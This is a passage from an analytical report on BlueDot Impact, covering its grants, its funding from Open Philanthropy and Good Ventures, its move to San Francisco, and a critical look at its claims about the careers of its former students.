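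The plan's weak point was funding. BlueDot estimated that the stockpiles for North America would cost $1 billion to $20 billion. In its model pitch, it promised founders either a proven business or more than $100 million in philanthropy, but it was still looking for both. It thought grants were the most likely source and was testing whether companies would buy pandemic insurance that included the equipment. Experienced founders know how to sell to customers, but it was unclear who the customers would be.

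BlueDot's main web pages in late 2026 do not list a startup studio, though its staff have continued to study problems for founders. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, extended the layered approach to biological threats with four layers of their own: delay, detect, withstand and combat. They argued that the necessary measures already exist but lack teams to carry them out. Erwan, now BlueDot's chief executive, has also offered to mentor people who want to found an AI safety company, according to *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, a page from the research training programme MATS.

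### Grants and the move to San Francisco

In a post from early 2026, BlueDot Impact reported making 77 "rapid grants" worth just over $50,000 in total, averaging about $650. Most went to course participants and facilitators and paid for computing power or access to commercial models. Staff thought some of the best grants had paid for other things, so they opened the scheme to events and community building and raised the limit to $10,000, though applicants still had to belong to BlueDot's community.

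By late 2026 anyone could apply for a rapid grant of up to $20,000, whether or not they had taken a course. The form takes about 15 minutes. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists 1,359 rapid grants worth $4.3 million. BlueDot had said early in the year that its standards were, if anything, rising, but it is unlikely to have examined so many applications closely. A lighter review may be reasonable for grants that average about $3,200.

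BlueDot gives larger sums to people leaving their jobs. It has awarded 84 career transition grants totalling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000 each. It has also given $1.5 million to 19 new projects and organisations, and about $800,000 to journalists, writers and other people who cover AI and biological risks.

The in-person programmes are for people who have already decided to do this work. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* describes the Deep Field Fellowship as eight weeks of full-time study in San Francisco for newcomers and people who know only one part of the field. BlueDot pays for flights, housing and food, and the next round starts in February 2027. Incubator Week is for people already working in or near the field. They bring a friend or colleague, spend five days finding out whether they would make good co-founders, and can receive up to $200,000. BlueDot also offers an AI security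 bootcamp, and in September 2026 it described a four-day experiment called Context Week, intended to help people understand AI safety and decide how to contribute.

BlueDot announced its expansion to San Francisco in 2025 and moved its headquarters there in 2026. It doesn't explain the move in its published history, but it probably chose the area because several leading AI companies are based there and it is a good place to meet founders and investors. The team had grown to 20 by late 2026. BlueDot lists seven of them under courses and nine under programmes, grants and "talent investing", so teaching no longer makes up most of the staff's work.

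Erwan set out the current strategy in September 2026 in a post called "What we're building at BlueDot". BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* summarises the strategy as making sure that the main problems in AI safety and biosecurity have "capable owners", and advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from open jobs. This advice makes sense if the field needs many more people than it has vacancies, but it is harder for a beginner to follow. BlueDot Impact's home page still leads with the simpler offer to "Build a career in AI safety, fast".

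### Where the money came from

BlueDot could not have done most of this on its earlier budget. Open Philanthropy first supported it in June 2022, shortly before its founding, but the later records do not give the amount. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* lists a subsequent grant of £300,000 (about $389,000) in mid-2023.

In August 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to BlueDot of about $4.98 million over two years, almost all of the $5 million BlueDot had asked for, according to Open Philanthropy's original notice. The recorded amount was changed to $2.47 million in February 2025. Good Ventures, the foundation that has financed much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, records the change but does not explain it. The new amount is almost exactly half the original, so the next grant may have replaced the second year of this one.

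That next grant was ten times as large. Good Ventures lists $25,649,888 over three years for general support, and BlueDot's history dates a sum of about $25 million to 2025. That is about $8.5 million a year, roughly four times what BlueDot had planned to spend in 2024. BlueDot does not mention money among its reasons for rebuilding the programme. But a small team with several times its old budget can afford to give some of it away, and the grant probably influenced what BlueDot did next as much as o3 did.

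The known grants from 2023 to 2025 add up to $28.5 million, or $31 million if the 2024 grant is counted at its original size. BlueDot put its total funding at $34 million in late 2025, so most of its money until then came from one funder. A year later the total was $71 million. No funder's public record of the other $37 million has turned up. BlueDot plans to use its larger budget to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year.

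## What became of the people who took the courses?

BlueDot Impact has published one detailed study of its former students' careers. The study, published in May 2024, covers the alignment course that began in January 2022, which offered places to 342 of its 450 applicants. BlueDot estimated that 18 of those 342 people were working on AI safety when it accepted them. Two years later, by its count, 123 were doing so roughly full-time.

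### The 2022 students

Staff worked out the starting figure from the application forms, which asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. For the later figure, they searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and sent former students a survey in January 2024. BlueDot gives the result as 37 per cent, though 123 out of 342 is 36 per cent.

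BlueDot then divided the 105 newcomers by what they had written in their applications. Of these, 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot credited the course with helping them find useful jobs sooner and do them better. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, either because they intended to do something else or because they had done no career planning. After comparing their original plans with their survey answers, BlueDot believed that most of the 20 would not have been in the field without the course, but in the conclusion of the same post it credited the course with all 20.

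The course cost £440 for each of the 342 people, or about £150,000 in total. That is roughly £1,400 per newcomer, or £7,500 for each of the 20 people BlueDot thinks it redirected. If the course changed the careers of only five of them, it cost £30,000 for each, which is still less than BlueDot's average career transition grant today. The value to the other 85 depends on how much time the course saved them, which BlueDot did not estimate. If it saved them six months each, the total would be more than 40 years of work.

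### Would they have entered the field anyway?

The 342 people are those who received an offer. There are no reliable attendance records, so some of the 123 may have joined one call or none. BlueDot made both counts itself and did not publish its rule for deciding who was "working on AI safety".

A bigger problem is that BlueDot had no comparison group. Excluding the 18 who were already in the field, 105 of 324 students entered it, or about a third. All of them had chosen to apply for a course on AI alignment, so many might have entered the field anyway. Students who answered the summer 2021 survey recalled that, before the course, they had put their chance of an AI safety career at 57.5 per cent on average. If the 2022 students had similar expectations, fewer of them entered the field within two years than they would have predicted. The course may still have helped, since people tend to overestimate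 how readily they will change careers, and some need more than two years. But a third is not obviously more than would have entered the field without the course.

The number of jobs also grew. ChatGPT came out ten months after the course began, and in November 2023 the British government set up its AI Safety Institute, where some of BlueDot's former students have worked. BlueDot noted in the study that graduates now had far more opportunities, and expected better results from its later courses for that reason. The extra opportunities are also a reason to give the course less of the credit for the 2022 result.

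BlueDot could have looked up the 108 applicants who received no offer, since it had asked them for the same information. They were presumably weaker on average, so a lower success rate among them would not prove that the course worked, but a similar rate would have suggested that it might not have. Jones looked up a few rejected applicants from the March 2024 round, and they seemed either to have entered AI safety or to be making serious efforts to.

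Bernardi wrote in 2024 that people take a course because its subject already interests them, "so you'll never know the counterfactual". He suggested measuring narrower things, such as how many students finish a project that builds towards a career, or how well they do in a test. He is right that nobody can know what a particular student would have done without the course, but an organisation can still estimate the course's average effect. A shortage of facilitators usually limited the number of places, so BlueDot could have chosen among borderline applicants by lottery and tracked both those who got a place and those who didn't. It does not seem to have tried this, and no outside evaluation of the courses has turned up.

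### What the students learned

BlueDot has better records for its 2024 courses because by then it was logging attendance automatically. The table combines the figures in BlueDot Impact's review of the June 2024 alignment course with Jones's estimate for early 2023. The percentages are shares of the students on the course.

| | Early 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the last teaching session | 44% (estimate) | 71% | 67% |
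| Submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | No figure | 15% | 28% |

The review gives the 71 and 67 per cent as attendance at session 8. But Jones reported in July that 74 per cent of the March students came to session 7, the last teaching session, and 54 per cent to session 8, when the projects began. So the 71 per cent is probably a revised figure for session 7. Staff thought attendance had slipped in June because they had made the course a week longer.

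These records cast doubt on Bernardi's recollection that 75 to 80 per cent of students came to all eight discussions. In March 2024 only about 30 per cent of students missed no more than one session. His figure is much closer to the share who came to the last teaching session that spring, which he may have had in mind. It cannot be based on good records from the earlier courses, because BlueDot Impact says it was not tracking attendance at the start of 2023.

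The rise in projects is more impressive. For the June round, staff kept students in their existing cohorts during the project phase, gave them templates for the proposal and write-up, and showed them good examples. Students had about 20 hours for their projects. To count as high-quality, a project had to be new, well explained, likely to be useful to others and directly relevant to AI safety. Some of the improvement may have come from a change of judges. In March BlueDot used its staff, facilitators and contacts, while in June it advertised for judges and gave candidates a trial task. It also told students earlier what the judges would look for.

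Staff assessed the June course against three aims, motivation, skills and context (knowledge of the field), and were satisfied only with context. They rated the course "okay, but not excellent" on motivation. Students often did not grasp how serious the catastrophic risks were, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot wanted them to work on.

They gave the same rating for skills, by which they meant critical thinking, clear writing and "research taste", the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones. Most students' research taste had improved only from "poor" to "okay". Many hiring managers had told BlueDot that people trying to enter AI safety lacked these skills. The course was therefore best at teaching knowledge and weaker at teaching the skills employers said were missing. That makes it harder to give the teaching most of the credit when former students find jobs.

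BlueDot Impact also interviewed some of the June students and asked them to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they had studied about eight weeks earlier. In this training method, people compare a model's answers, and developers use those preferences to train the model to give answers that people rate highly. Most students remembered the method correctly, if vaguely, and knew that it can produce answers that flatter people or only look right. Few could explain how developers use the preferences to train the model.

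Several of the students called it the best course they had ever taken, including their university classes. One had previously studied the curriculum alone and regretted not starting with the taught course. A policy analyst said the technical material helped in a job where AI moved quickly and many people published misinformation. Others found the course unbalanced, but as many wanted less on long-term risks as wanted less on near-term ones. BlueDot also wrote to people who had dropped out, but none of them replied, so the interviews cover only students who stayed.

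The March survey went to everyone BlueDot had accepted. Asked what had been most valuable, 63 per cent of respondents mentioned the readings and exercises, half mentioned the group discussions, and 7 per cent mentioned career guidance. Students could value the course highly without thinking it had helped them find a job.

### Later claims about jobs

Before the 2022 study, BlueDot had mainly offered its number of graduates and a collection of testimonials as evidence of success. The study introduced a fairly clear measure, whether someone worked roughly full-time on AI safety. Three weeks later, according to the dates on its blog, BlueDot loosened that measure in its Case for Support, telling donors that the same 123 people worked in "impactful AI safety roles". The study had not assessed what any of them achieved in their jobs.

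In 2025 BlueDot Impact said that around 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 people it had trained were in "high-impact jobs", which included policy and biosecurity as well as technical safety. BlueDot did not define the term, explain how it had counted, or say how many of the 1,000 had held such jobs before taking a course. Later that year it counted about 2,000 people working full-time on AI safety. Its former students could have made up a large part of that group, because the courses are a common way into the field and some people take them when they already work in it. But the 1,000 probably also included people in other jobs, for instance in government or biosecurity.

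By November 2026 BlueDot Impact was saying on its home page that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". It again gave no definition or method. The figure is hard to compare with the 2022 study's, which covered everyone who had received an offer and followed them for two years. BlueDot's alumni rose from about 6,000 to more than 10,000 in under a year, and a quarter of the increase would be about 1,000 people. In October, on a podcast listed on BlueDot's blog, Erwan estimated that two to three thousand people were working full-time to make AI go well. Either BlueDot's recent graduates already make up a third or more of the field, or "impactful roles" includes much more than full-time work in it. BlueDot does not say whether someone living on one of its grants counts.

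The way BlueDot now chooses students should also raise the figure. In April 2026 it said it rejected more than half of the applicants to AGI Strategy and about three quarters of the applicants to its governance course. It looks for people who are already applying for jobs, going to events, writing or building things, and it tells applicants to ask themselves first, "Will I act on this fully within six months?" This is a sensible way to allocate places, but many people who can honestly answer yes would probably find work within six months even without the course.

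BlueDot's staff have since begun to question jobs as a goal. In November 2026, Li-Lian Ang published a post on BlueDot's blog called "Don't just get a job, solve the problem". The post fits BlueDot's newer aim of finding "capable owners" for the main problems. BlueDot has not published how many problems now have an owner because of its courses, and its home page still advertises roles.

### What students and job-seekers say

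The 2022 study drew very few comments on the EA Forum. Two readers congratulated BlueDot, one of them saying they were "proud to be among that 37%", and nobody questioned the method.

Students said more in an earlier discussion there, when the course was still called AGI Safety Fundamentals. They said they now knew the vocabulary and the main lines of research, felt more confident asking questions, and could tell when prominent people disagreed. One valued the course because it made people do the reading and gave them the chance to use a term wrongly and have somebody correct them. Another had become much more motivated to work on the problem, but found it hard to separate the course's effect from that of recent events. Bernardi's difficulty evidently applies to the students too, since even they may not know what the course changed.

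They complained mainly about the arguments. One student had hoped for more discussion of whether AI is an existential risk at all, found little, and finished with much the same opinion as before. Another wanted more counter-arguments, and a third worried that some research approaches seemed out of date. These few students had enjoyed the course enough to write about it, so their criticisms are probably more informative than their praise.

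More recent discussion on the Forum has been about what happens after a course. In interviews reported there in 2026, 18 professionals trying to move into AI safety, with 15 years' experience on average, described the job market, as did seven people who led organisations or worked on recruitment. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager said that each round brought at least 20 candidates who looked qualified straight away. Seven of the professionals could no longer justify putting more into the attempt. Most of the 18 had come forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, so they may have been unusually frustrated. Their complaints were about the field as a whole, not BlueDot in particular.

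The same interviews suggest that employers struggle to find suitable people despite having many applicants. Employers left posts empty for months because they feared hiring the wrong person, and some found that people with impressive CVs did badly on a sample of the work. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026), another Forum post, presents the problem as a shortage of mid-career people, especially in communications, operations and management. It argues that most routes into the field suit beginners, because few established professionals will give up a good salary for a three-month fellowship with no job at the end. The author likes BlueDot's career transition grants, but thinks something else has to interest such people in AI safety first, and proposes inviting them to short workshops. One sceptical commenter suspected that the difficulty of getting in usefully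 selects for committed people.

A placement adds more to the field when suitable candidates are scarce. If an employer already has 20 of them, a former BlueDot student who gets the job has mostly displaced someone who would have done it nearly as well. The same student adds a worker to the field if the employer would otherwise have left the post empty. BlueDot counts each case as one person in an impactful role.
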